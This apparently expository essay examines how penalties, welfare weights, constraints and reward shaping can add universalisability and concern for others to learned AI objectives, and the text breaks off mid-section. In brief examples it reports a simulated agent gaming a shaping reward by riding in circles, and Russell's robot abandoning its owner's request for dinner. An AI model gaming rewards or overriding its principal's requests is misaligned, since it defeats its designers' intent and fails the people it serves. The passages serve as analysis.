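# Building universalisability and concern for others' welfare into learned objectives: penalties and reweighting

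## The two moral requirements and the places where they can enter a learned objective

In value learning, an AI system infers what to aim at from people's choices, comparisons or statements, so nobody has to specify the aim by hand. The result is a learned objective, a function that gives every outcome a score, which the system then tries to maximise. But people can be selfish, spiteful or partial, and even a system that learns perfectly from a selfish person ends up with selfish aims. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that supporters of aligning AI with human preferences already count such anti-social preferences among the difficulties of their approach.

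Moral philosophy offers two requirements that a designer might add to a learned objective. Universalisability is the requirement that one could accept everyone in the same position acting on the same rule. Concern for welfare is the requirement that one give other people's good a positive weight in one's decisions. Philosophers have long disputed whether anyone who meets the first must also meet the second. If so, a designer who built in universalisability would not have to build in concern for welfare separately.

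Suppose an agent acts for one person, its principal, and must pick one of three plans that also affect the neighbours.

| Plan | Payoff to the principal | Payoff to the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −6 |
| B | 8 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 5 |

The table treats the neighbours as one party and puts everyone's payoffs on a single scale, which is a large assumption. An agent that serves only its principal picks A, because 10 is higher than 8 or 6. Moving from A to C would lower the principal's payoff by four points and raise the neighbours' by eleven. The agent is working correctly when it ignores that gain, because its objective gives the neighbours' payoffs no weight.

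### How a system comes to have an objective

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. In each state of its environment, the agent takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The reward function is the rule that sets these numbers. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, and training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time. The distinction between reward function and policy matters because a designer can change what an agent does without changing the reward it learns from.

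Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) gives the example of a robot that watches a human demonstrate a task and learns both to imitate the demonstration and what the task rewards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts from comparisons. People say which of two outputs they prefer, a separate reward model learns to give the preferred output the higher score, and those scores then serve as the reward when the system trains.

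Either way, the designer needs an assumption about how choices relate to wants, since nobody chooses flawlessly. The most common one in machine learning, according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, is called Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here $c$ is an option, $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is the utility the chooser expects from it, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose what they want. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they get closer to always choosing the option with the highest expected utility.

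Suppose a learner considers only two explanations of its principal's choices: he cares only about his own payoff, or he cares about the sum of his payoff and the neighbours'. With $\beta = 1$, a selfish principal picks plan A about 87% of the time, while one who cares about the sum (4 for A, 8 for B, 11 for C) picks it less than 0.1% of the time. If the learner starts with even odds and sees him choose A once, it will favour the selfish explanation by roughly a thousand to one.

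Each of those explanations is a candidate objective. The page on value learning at LessWrong, a discussion forum, credits Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value* with the proposal that an agent should hold "a pool of possible utility functions" and give each a probability based on what it has observed. The agent ranks its actions by their expected value across the whole pool, so it doesn't have to choose a single candidate.

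Real inference is messier than this, because people err systematically, through loss aversion or the framing of a question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a more serious problem from a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, which is that even by favouring simple explanations, a learner cannot distinguish the intuitive account of a person from the hypothesis that they act to frustrate their own preferences. In these cases the learner fails to find out what someone wants, whereas the problem with the selfish principal is that the learner has correctly inferred what he wants.

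### What universalisability requires

Immanuel Kant held that one should act only on a maxim that one could at the same time will as a universal law. A maxim is a personal policy of the form "I will do this, in such circumstances, to bring about that end". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* presents this as a procedure in which one states the maxim, recasts it as a law of nature on which everyone acts, asks whether one can conceive of acting on the maxim in that world, and, if so, asks whether one could rationally will to do so.

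A lying promise fails at the third step. If everybody lied whenever it helped them, the practice of giving one's word could not exist, and the liar needs that practice to deceive anyone. A policy of never helping others passes the third step but fails the fourth. A policy that can't be conceived as universal is strictly prohibited, while one that fails at the last step creates only a duty to do the opposite sometimes and to some extent.

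That difference matters for the three plans. Kant's test seems to rule out Plan A, though much depends on how the maxim is worded. Plan B is less clear. A principal who never helped his neighbours would fail the test, but one who picks B today and helps them next month would not. The test therefore does not require the agent to choose Plan C on this occasion.

The wording problem arises because a universal rule can still be very specific. R. M. Hare, the twentieth-century British philosopher who did most to revive universalisability, distinguished "universal" from "general". A universal rule names no individuals, while a general rule covers a wide class of cases, and generality is a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives the example that "Always give true evidence on oath" is less general than "Always give true evidence" but just as universal.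 In *Could Kant Have Been a Utilitarian?*, Hare (1997) observes that someone might will as a universal law that people break promises in exactly that person's present situation, where they can get away with it and promising survives. An agent that may describe its circumstances in as much detail as it likes can therefore find a universal rule to permit nearly anything.

Universalisability also comes in different strengths. The weakest version requires only that a person believe their judgement is correct from every point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) gives the example of a racist who meets this requirement because he sincerely thinks that the well-being of one race matters less and that everyone, including members of that race, ought to agree. A stronger version requires that he would endorse the same judgement if he occupied any of the other positions.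 His judgement almost certainly fails this test, but nearly every other moral judgement may fail it too. Kant's version also seems to rule out some innocent conduct, such as releasing a debtor out of generosity, an objection the entry attributes to David Wiggins.

### What concern for welfare requires, and what "impartial" adds

Concern for welfare comes in degrees. If the agent weights the neighbours' payoff at one hundredth of the principal's, it has some concern for them, but far too little to make it abandon plan A. Requiring concern therefore does little to determine the agent's choice until someone sets the weight.

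Impartiality is relative to a group and a respect, so calling an agent "impartial" does not by itself settle the question. Under Bernard Gert's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on impartiality adopts as a starting point, an agent is impartial toward a group in some respect if its actions in that respect are not influenced by which members gain or lose. An agent that ignores all its neighbours equally is therefore impartial among them, but not between them and its principal.

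Impartiality strengthens universalisability by requiring people to make no exception of themselves and to judge their own acts by the standard they apply to others. When it is added to concern for welfare, everyone's welfare gets equal weight. The plans then score 4, 8 and 11, so the agent picks C. Strict consequentialists demand impartiality in every choice. On their view, a parent may not feed her own children if she could do more good by feeding hungrier strangers. Deontologists, who start from what is right to do rather than from the total of good, generally reject this demand. They let people favour their own projects and families in everyday life and reserve impartial treatment for special roles, such as sitting on a jury. Many of them defend that permission on impartial grounds, because everyone gets it.

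An agent that acts for a principal is hard to place in this debate, because its role is to favour the principal's interests. Few people, for example, would hire an accountant who gave the tax office's interests the same weight as theirs. Concern for welfare does not by itself entail giving everyone's interests equal weight, which is only one possible setting.

### Hare's step from one requirement to the other

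Hare thought that universalisability, properly understood, already contains equal concern. His early argument, from *Freedom and Reason* (1963), concerns a creditor who owes money to a third person, under a law that lets creditors jail their debtors. If the creditor merely says "I will jail my debtor", there may be no arguing with him. If he says "I ought to jail my debtor", he endorses a rule under which his own creditor should jail him too, and he will probably not want to prescribe that. The argument still applies if he owes nobody anything, because the rule also covers the hypothetical case in which he is in the debtor's position.

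Hare admitted that this version fails against a fanatic who believes that debtors, himself included, deserve a hard time. The later version, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), was meant to work against him too. There Hare argued that to suppose oneself in another person's position is to give that person's preferences weight as if they were one's own. Anyone who prescribes for every position in the case must therefore weigh all the preferences by their strength, regardless of whose they are. Hare concludes that the only maxims to survive are those that produce the best overall result, judged impartially, for everyone affected. The principal would have to imagine himself both collecting the 10 and bearing the −6, and do the same for plans B and C. He would then choose plan C, without any separate concern for the neighbours having been added.

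This result is attractive for a designer, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on impartiality reports that most moral philosophers doubt that an essentially formal requirement can yield so demanding a conclusion. The encyclopedia's entry on Hare locates the weakness in the claim that the logic of "I" and "ought" alone forces equal weighting. It also raises the question of which preferences to count, since counting all of them would include people's wishes about what their neighbours eat or do in bed. On Hare's own account, anyone can avoid the argument by declining to make moral judgements.

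In *Why Couldn't Kant Be A Utilitarian?*, Terada accepts Hare's reading of the universal law formula, including the role of imagining oneself in every position, but still rejects the utilitarian conclusion. Terada argues that, for Kant, happiness has no ultimate value of its own. It matters because free rational beings, who have value in themselves, set it as their end, so we owe them respect for their freedom to be happy in their own way. On this view, we have a duty to care about other people but no obvious licence to trade one person's ends against another's for a better total. Terada leaves open why rational beings have this value.

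The disputed step is counting the neighbours' preferences as if they were the principal's, and in software the designer has to add it deliberately. Without it, a program that calculates how its principal would fare if everyone acted as he does protects the neighbours only to the extent that he could end up in their place.

### Four places to intervene

Most of the published work changes either the reward or the policy. Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed papers on ethical behaviour in reinforcement learning that appeared before January 2024 and sorted them by the component each one altered. Their table lists 22 papers under the reward function and eight under the policy, including three that appear under both. When the system learns its objective from people, a designer can also intervene earlier, by changing the data or the probabilities of the candidate objectives. The two broad kinds of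 tool are penalties and reweighting. A penalty subtracts from the score of an act, outcome or candidate objective that breaks a moral requirement. Reweighting changes how much each term of an objective, each person or each candidate objective counts.

A designer can build the requirements into the data by leaving out the occasions on which the principal harmed his neighbours, or by counting the neighbours' comparisons alongside his. Both are forms of reweighting. A penalty is hard to apply to a record of choices, because it contains no scores to subtract from. Penalties need numerical ratings, which the designer can lower for plans that hurt others. Edited data also give the learner a false picture of the principal, which is a problem if the system must predict what he will do.

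**The distribution over candidate objectives.** After one choice of plan A, the learner described earlier favoured the selfish objective by a thousand to one. If the designer had started it at ten thousand to one in favour of the objective that counts the neighbours, that objective would still lead by ten to one. After a second choice of A, the selfish one would lead by a hundred to one. Enough evidence can overcome any starting weight except zero. A penalty can act here too, since subtracting from the logarithm of a probability multiplies the probability by a factor less than one. Neither reweighting nor a penalty can promote an objective that is not among the candidates.

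The designer has the most freedom to use penalties and reweighting in the objective itself. The designer can subtract points for any loss to the neighbours, or give a positive weight to their payoff, which previously had none. A penalty that stops once the neighbours are no worse off can move the agent from A to B, but gives it no reason to go on to C.

**The choice of actions.** The designer can also leave the learned objective unchanged and intervene when the agent selects a plan, either by subtracting from A's score or by imposing a constraint, a limit that the policy must respect even if it loses reward by doing so. Reweighting is possible here only if the selection step combines several scores, such as one for the principal and one for the neighbours. An agent under such a constraint carries out plan B while its objective still ranks A first, and it would go back to A if the constraint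 failed. An observer who saw only its choices among these three plans could not tell it from an agent that had come to prefer B.

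## When a penalty and a change of weights amount to the same thing

Let $u$ stand for the principal's payoff and $v$ for the neighbours', so that the three plans are A (10, −6), B (8, 0) and C (6, 5). A designer who wants to keep the agent away from plan A can charge it λ points for every unit the neighbours lose:

$$\text{score} = u - \lambda \max(0, -v)$$

Plan A now scores 10 − 6λ. Plans B and C keep their scores of 8 and 6 because nobody loses under either of them. Once λ exceeds 1/3, the agent switches from A to B. Raising λ further never makes it choose C, because C always scores two points less than B.

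The designer could instead give the neighbours' payoff a welfare weight, $w$, which is how much one unit of others' welfare counts relative to one unit of the principal's payoff. The score becomes $u + wv$, or 10 − 6w for A, 8 for B and 6 + 5w for C. The agent picks A when $w$ is below 1/3, B when it is between 1/3 and 0.4, and C when it is above 0.4.

Each threshold is the number of points the principal loses per unit the neighbours gain. Moving from A to B loses the principal 2 points and spares the neighbours 6 units of harm, so the threshold is a third. Moving from B to C loses the principal another 2 points and gives the neighbours 5 units, so the threshold is 0.4. An agent with welfare weight $w$ makes each move whose threshold is below $w$. The harm penalty counts only the first six units, so an agent under it would not move from B to C, however small the principal's loss.

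### The zero point

It would be natural to conclude that penalties prevent harm and positive weights produce help, but the minus sign turns out to be irrelevant. Suppose the designer charges the agent for any shortfall below $v = 5$:

$$\text{score} = u - \lambda \max(0, 5 - v)$$

Plan A scores 10 − 11λ, B scores 8 − 5λ and C scores 6. The agent switches from A to B at λ = 1/3 and from B to C at λ = 0.4, exactly as with the welfare weight. None of the three plans gives the neighbours more than 5, so each plan's score is $u + \lambda v - 5\lambda$. The last term is the same for every plan, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The penalty therefore makes the agent help the neighbours once λ exceeds 0.4, even though it never raises a plan's score.

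The difference is the zero point, the level of others' welfare at which the penalty stops applying. If the zero point $z$ is between 0 and 5, the agent goes on to C only when λ exceeds $2/z$.

| Rule | λ or w at which A gives way to B | λ or w at which B gives way to C |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, zero point 0 | 1/3 | never |
| Penalty, zero point 1 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Penalty, zero point 2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Penalty, zero point 5 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
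| Welfare weight | 1/3 | 0.4 |

The match between the last two rows depends on which plans are available. If we add a plan D that gives the principal 5 and the neighbours 7, an agent with a welfare weight above 1/2 picks D. An agent with the penalty whose zero point is 5 still scores D one point below C, however large the penalty is. A penalty and a welfare weight rank plans identically as long as no plan takes the neighbours past the zero point. Whoever sets the zero point therefore decides when further gains to the neighbours stop counting.

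A designer can easily make that decision without noticing. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a robot that carries a package over a narrow bridge. The robot may bump people into the river, or meet people who have already fallen in and will drown unless it rescues them. If the designer measures harm against what would have happened without the robot, walking past a drowning person incurs no penalty. If the designer instead sets the zero point at everyone being safely out of the water, the same penalty gives the robot a reason to attempt a rescue. Dargasz handles the two duties separately. Not pushing people is a moral constraint, which a shield can enforce by blocking actions, and rescuing them is a moral task, which the agent has to train for.

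A penalty need not stop so abruptly. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, compared several smooth functions that count losses more heavily than gains. They wanted each function to equal zero at zero so that an agent could compare an action with doing nothing. One function leaves the main payoff as it is and subtracts the square of any violation of a moral or safety measure, where the measure can never rise above zero. If the neighbours' losses count as the violation, the three plans score −26, 8 and 6, and the agent picks B. Another function applies a logarithm to gains and an exponential to losses for every payoff. The plans then score about −400, 2.2 and 3.7, and the agent picks C. Both functions penalise plan A far more than a linear function would. The agent picks C under the logarithmic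 function because only that function keeps rising as the neighbours' payoff increases above zero.

### How a constraint becomes a weight

Under a constraint, the designer names a level and no price: maximise $u$, subject to $v \ge 0$. Among the three plans the answer is B. Lagrange's method, the standard tool for such problems, turns the constraint into a weight by attaching a multiplier λ to it and looking for the value at which the two pull evenly:

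$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\text{plan}}\ \left(u + \lambda v\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the welfare-weight score with λ in place of $w$. Any multiplier from 1/3 to 0.4 makes B a best plan. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, state the general result for convex problems, where a blend of two solutions never scores worse than the same blend of their scores. If such a problem has multipliers, its constrained optimum also optimises a plain weighted sum whose weights are the multipliers.

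A program can find the multiplier as it learns. It starts λ at zero, lets the agent choose, and then updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda - \eta v)$$

where η is a small step size. While the agent keeps choosing A, λ climbs by 6η a round. Once it passes 1/3 the agent switches to B, where $v$ is zero, and λ stops moving. Nobody had to know the figure 1/3 in advance.

This matters because the right coefficient is hard to guess. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier under the requirement that it give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 of them did. The classifier trained with multipliers was 84% accurate at the target, against 74% for the nearest fixed coefficient.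 A finer search might have found a good coefficient, as they concede, but each attempt costs a full training run. (Ethical embedding, a technique from machine ethics, replaces this trial and error with a calculation of a sufficient weight.)

Their other complaint is about accountability. Changing "no harm" to "a little harm" visibly relaxes a constraint, but lowering λ from 0.35 to 0.3 looks like routine tuning, even though it sends the agent back to plan A. They do accept that a penalty suits a quantity people really are willing to trade, and that a constraint which holds on the training data may fail on new data.

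### A plan that no weight selects

If plan B is slightly worse for the principal, at (7.5, 0) instead of (8, 0), moving from A to B gives up 2.5 points for 6 units, or about 0.42 per unit. Moving from B to C gives up 1.5 points for 5 units, or 0.3 per unit. An agent willing to give up 0.42 points per unit is also willing to give up 0.3, so it never stops at B. It picks A when $w$ is below 4/11 (about 0.36) and C when $w$ is above it. At exactly 4/11, A and C tie at about 7.82, still ahead of B's 7.5.

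The constraint $v \ge 0$ selects B because B has the higher payoff of the two plans that satisfy it. In multi-objective optimisation, B is called Pareto-optimal because no other plan is at least as good for both parties and better for one. It is also called unsupported because no weighted sum ranks it first.

The same thing happens in continuous problems. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 1. The answer is $x = \arcsin \varepsilon$. But if the designer minimises $\cos x + c \sin x$, every coefficient below 1 gives $\pi/2$, which breaks the requirement, and every coefficient above 1 gives 0, which satisfies it but makes $\cos x$ larger than necessary. Setting $c$ to the correct Lagrange multiplier doesn't give the right answer either. An adaptive multiplier did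 at all eight levels they tested, provided they damped its updates.

The harm penalty does select the new plan B once λ exceeds 5/12, because plan A's score of 10 − 6λ then falls below B's 7.5, and C always scores less than B. The shortfall penalty with its zero point at 5 never selects B, and neither does the welfare weight. The harm penalty succeeds because it has a kink at zero, above which further gains to the neighbours stop counting. Ramirez and colleagues accordingly exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise only violations, from their criticism of fixed weights.

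Whether missing B is a fault depends on what the designer wants. If she values the neighbours' welfare at a constant rate, she loses nothing, because B isn't the best plan whatever that rate is. If she wants the principal to do as well as possible without harming anyone, no welfare weight achieves that.

### Meeting the constraint on average

An agent that may randomise can also follow C with probability 6/11 and the selfish plan A with probability 5/11. The neighbours' average payoff is then (6 × 5 − 5 × 6)/11 = 0, so the mixture satisfies $v \ge 0$ on average. The principal's average payoff is 86/11, or about 7.82, which is more than the new plan B gives. But the neighbours still lose six units in the 5 runs out of 11 that follow A.

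Constraints on averages are common in reinforcement learning. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes a constrained Markov decision process as a task with several reward functions, one to maximise and the others to restrict what policies can do. *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*, by Brantley, Dudík and colleagues, proves guarantees for learning under constraints on expected values.

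The multiplier update produces the same mixture even if nobody intended it. With the new B, the agent chooses A whenever λ is below 4/11 and C whenever it is above. Each round of A raises λ by 6η and each round of C lowers it by 5η, so λ stays near 4/11 with five rounds of A for every six of C. With the original B, the process could settle, because B's 8 is more than the mixture's 7.82.

The designer also can't get this mixture by fixing the multiplier at 4/11 and using the result as an ordinary reward. At that weight A and C tie, so always choosing A scores as well as any mixture of the two. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*. No reward function that stays fixed over time can express every goal that depends on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action, a class that includes constrained problems.

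If every run affects the same neighbours and their gains make up for their losses, they may have little to complain about. But if each run affects different people, five households lose six units each so that the average comes out at zero, and Kant, as Terada reads him, does not permit that kind of trade between persons. A designer who objects to it has to impose the constraint on every run, which excludes A altogether, and test single episodes as well as averages.

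### Penalties on what a model is likely to produce

So far the agent has always taken its best-scoring plan. Language models choose among outputs with certain probabilities, and developers who train them on human feedback usually add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, often the same model before this stage of training. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

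$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $y$ ranges over the possible outputs and $r$ is the reward. Here β is the strength of the pull toward the reference, so it divides the reward, whereas the β of Boltzmann rationality multiplied utility.

Lagrange's method applies again, this time to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative for each output to zero gives

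$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta - \mu = 0$$

with μ as the multiplier. The terms β and μ are the same for every output, so

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Subtracting a penalty $p$ from the reward of one output multiplies its odds relative to each unpenalised output by $\exp(-p/\beta)$. With $\beta = 1$, a penalty of 3 cuts those odds to about a twentieth of their previous value.

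Suppose the reference model picks each of the three original plans a third of the time, and β = 1.

| Moral term | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Harm penalty, λ = 1/2 | 24.5% | 66.5% | 9.0% |
| Harm penalty, λ without limit | 0% | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| Welfare weight, w = 1/2 | 12.2% | 33.1% | 54.7% |

The harm penalty makes plan C more frequent, because the probability taken from A goes to B and C in proportion to what they already had. C stays 0.135 times as likely as B however high λ rises, so its share never gets above about 12%. An observer who saw only C's share rise from 1.6% might think the system had become more helpful, when in fact A had only become rarer.

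The formula also shows that a penalty on the reward can have the same effect as a change in the reference model. If the designer leaves the selfish reward alone and edits the earlier training data until the reference model's odds of producing A are a twentieth of what they were, the trained model will almost exactly match the second row of the table. The equivalence fails if the reference model gives an output such as C zero probability, because no finite reward will then make the trained model produce it.

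### Moral terms that cancel out

Some terms that look moral have no effect on what an agent finally learns to do. They come from reward shaping, the practice of adding an extra term $F$ to the reward so that the agent learns faster. A carelessly chosen term changes the goal, as in an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm that Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of university slides. A simulated cyclist earned reward for riding towards its destination and was not penalised for riding away, so it rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point.

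Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of term that avoids this. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, a potential, to each state, and on every move from state $s$ to state $s'$ add

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ, a number below 1, is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step into the future. The policies that are optimal with the extra term are then exactly those that were optimal without it. Conversely, if the designer may assume nothing about the task's rewards or transitions, no other form of added term carries this guarantee. The reason is that the additions cancel along any path:

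$$\bigl[\gamma \Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\bigr] + \gamma \bigl[\gamma \Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\bigr] + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} \bigl[\gamma \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})\bigr] = -\Phi(s_0) + \gamma^{T} \Phi(s_T)$$

If the potentials are bounded, the last term shrinks to nothing as $T$ grows, and every policy's total shifts by the same constant, $-\Phi(s_0)$.

Someone who wants the agent to care about the neighbours might well choose their current welfare as the potential. The shaping term would then penalise the agent whenever they became worse off and reward it whenever they became better off. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent permanently lowers their welfare from 0 to −6. On that step the term is 0.9 × (−6) − 0 = −5.4. On every later step it is 0.9 × (−6) + 6 = 0.6. The discounted value of these later rewards is exactly 5.4, so they cancel the initial penalty.

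The result depends on details that a programmer could easily overlook. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that, in tasks that end, the cancellation requires a final potential that doesn't depend on the agent's actions, which is usually set to zero. If the three plans are one-step tasks and the designer follows that convention, the welfare term is zero for all of them and the agent picks A. If she instead uses the neighbours' actual welfare as the final potential, the term is 0.9v, which gives welfare a weight of 0.9, and the agent picks C.

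Leaving out γ also breaks the cancellation. With $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ as the term, the agent is penalised 6 for the permanent loss, and later steps don't offset it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) mentions a missing discount correction as one reason why reward terms written by a language model aren't guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. The lack of that guarantee is a defect in a term meant to speed up learning, but a moral term has to lack it, since its purpose is to change which policy is best. Even without the guarantee, a term may still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular task.

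A potential-based moral term can still mislead during training. Bahrpeyma describes a 2003 result by Wiewiora that, for simple learners that keep a table of values, adding such a term has the same effect as starting with different estimates of those values. An agent trained with the term could look considerate early on, then stop as experience corrected the estimates.

*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2017) adds terms to the reward that are meant to change the outcome. They are based on a comparison of the agent's action probabilities with a record of human behaviour. They penalise the agent for favouring actions that people almost never take, and reward it for taking actions that people usually take but it tends to neglect. In one test, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 room to fetch milk. The room contains 16 babies, five of them crying.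 The robot hurts a quiet baby if it runs over it and comforts a crying one if it stops by. The original reward counts only steps and milk, so all 48,620 shortest routes are equally good. Potential-based shaping could not break that tie because, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, it preserves the order of all policies' returns. With the added terms, the robot learned to avoid the quiet babies and comforted more of the crying ones than the "humans" in the record did. Those humans were simulated random walkers that followed the two rules 95% of the time, so the test is weak evidence of how well real human records would work.

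Rewards that differ by a potential-based term have the same optimal policies, so a learner can't tell from optimal behaviour alone which of them a person has. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 theorem to characterise every transformation of a reward that leaves the optimal policies unchanged. A designer who finds a term for the neighbours' welfare in a learned reward therefore can't assume that it affects which policies are optimal, because it may be potential-based.

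### Penalising candidate objectives

The designer can also apply penalties and weights to the candidate objectives of a value learner. If the learner gives candidate $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the agent maximises expected value, it acts on a single objective, the average of the candidates weighted by those probabilities. Suppose that every candidate has the form $u + w_i v$. Their average is then

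$$u + \left(\sum_i p_i w_i\right) v$$

The agent behaves as if it had one welfare weight, and that weight lies somewhere between the lowest and the highest among the candidates.

Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about its principal: he is selfish ($u$), or he is spiteful and gains half a point for every point the neighbours lose ($u - 0.5v$). The effective weight on $v$ lies between −0.5 and 0. If the designer removes the spiteful hypothesis, the weight rises to 0, its maximum, and the agent still picks A.

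Combining the candidates differently would not help, because both rank A above B and B above C. Any rule that respects unanimous rankings, such as judging each plan by its worst score, also picks A, so removing the spite from the objective has not changed what happens to the neighbours.

Now suppose the only candidates are $u$ and $u + v$. The effective weight equals the probability of $u + v$, so the agent picks B when that probability is between 1/3 and 0.4 and C when it is higher. The selfish candidate, $u$, ranks A first, and $u + v$ ranks C first. The range of the candidates limits the effective objective, but an agent unsure between them can still choose B, which neither ranks first.

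When the pool contains all three candidates, removing one can lead the agent to help. Suppose the learner assigns probability 0.5 to $u + v$, 0.2 to $u$ and 0.3 to the spiteful candidate. The effective weight is 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35, and the agent picks B. If the designer removes the spiteful candidate and rescales the rest, the probability of $u + v$ rises to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and the agent picks C. Penalising the spiteful candidate improved the agent's choice because the pool still contained a better candidate, whose probability rose.

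All of these thresholds assume that the candidates share a scale. Multiplying a candidate by ten leaves its ranking of the plans unchanged but gives it ten times the influence on the average. If the learner stores $10(u + v)$ instead of $u + v$, with $u$ again as the only rival, the candidate needs a probability of just over 0.06, rather than 0.4, for the agent to choose C. The principal could choose the same plans in both cases, so someone has to fix the scale before the probabilities can be interpreted.

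## Correcting selfish and spiteful preferences learned from one person

Once the candidate objectives share a scale, the designer chooses which ones the learner may consider. The learner then estimates how much weight a particular person gives to others' welfare, and the designer decides whether the agent should act on that weight.

Suppose again that every candidate has the form $u + wv$, where $w$ may be negative. Given the thresholds in the last section, if a principal who makes no mistakes picks plan A, his weight $w$ is below 1/3. A learner that estimates his weight correctly will therefore pick A on his behalf. Further observations don't help the neighbours, because they only make the estimate of his weight more precise.

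A principal with a weight below 1/3 might be selfish, meaning indifferent to the neighbours ($w = 0$), or spiteful ($w = -0.5$, as in the earlier example). Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the spiteful principal picks A about 99% of the time and the selfish one 87%, so seeing A once favours spite by odds of only 1.15 to one. The evidence is weak because the plan that hurts the neighbours most also benefits the principal most. To tell spite from selfishness, the learner has to see a choice in which harming the neighbours leaves the principal worse off.

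Suppose he can also pick plan E, which gives him 9 and the neighbours −12. A selfish principal still prefers A, but anyone with a weight below −1/6 prefers E. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences*, a short essay on this research, describes "money burning" games, in which economists deliberately give people this kind of choice. The games bring out a willingness to make others worse off even at one's own expense.

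It is better to let the learner find the weight of −0.5, keep that figure for predicting the person, and change only the weight in the agent's own objective. Leaving negative weights out of the candidates would prevent the learner from ever arriving at a spiteful objective, but it would also leave it with a poor model of a spiteful person. E is worse than A at every weight of zero or more, so the learner would have to treat each choice of E as an error, and even with the best-fitting β it would predict E less than 30% of the time. It would conclude that he chooses carelessly and would learn less from everything else he does.

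If the learner is unsure of the weight, the designer should correct each candidate weight before averaging them. If the weight is equally likely to be 1 or −0.5, the average is 0.25 and the agent picks A. A rule that raises negative weights to zero doesn't change that average, because it is already positive. Applying the rule to each candidate first changes −0.5 to 0, so the average becomes 0.5 and the agent picks C.

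### Keeping, cutting or replacing the weight

The designer can keep the learned weight, raise it to zero if it is negative, or replace it with a number of her own. The agent chooses among plans A, B, C and E as follows.

| Principal's own weight | Kept | Cut | Replaced with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (spiteful) | E | A | C |
| 0 (selfish) | A | A | C |
| 0.35 (somewhat considerate) | B | B | C |
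| 1 (impartial) | C | C | C |

Cutting changes only the first row, where the neighbours still lose six units. Without E, it changes nothing. This correction protects people only from someone who would accept a loss to hurt them, not from someone who hurts them for their own gain.

Setting the weight to 1 gives plan C in every row, but the agent then no longer learns how much others matter. It can still learn from the principal's choices what counts as a gain for him, which is much of the purpose of value learning. Strict impartiality also has a practical drawback, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates in *Human Compatible* (2019) with a household robot called Robbie. Robbie's owner comes home starving and asks for dinner, but Robbie replies that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. Russell points out that nobody would buy such a robot, so it would do no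 good in Somalia either. Among these plans, any weight above 0.4 leads to C, so the designer doesn't need to set it to 1.

### Russell's caring factors

Russell's account of selfishness and spite uses two people, Alice and Bob. If $a$ and $b$ are their own levels of well-being, their overall utilities are

$$U_A = a + C_{AB}\, b, \qquad U_B = b + C_{BA}\, a$$

The caring factor $C_{AB}$ measures how much Alice cares about Bob, and corresponds to the principal's weight $w$. If it is positive, Alice will give up some of her own well-being for his. If it is zero, she will take whatever she can for herself, even if Bob starves. If it is negative, she gains from Bob's loss even when her own circumstances stay the same, which Russell calls "negative altruism".

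Robbie tries to help both of them, let's say by maximising the sum of their utilities:

$$U_A + U_B = (1 + C_{BA})\, a + (1 + C_{AB})\, b$$

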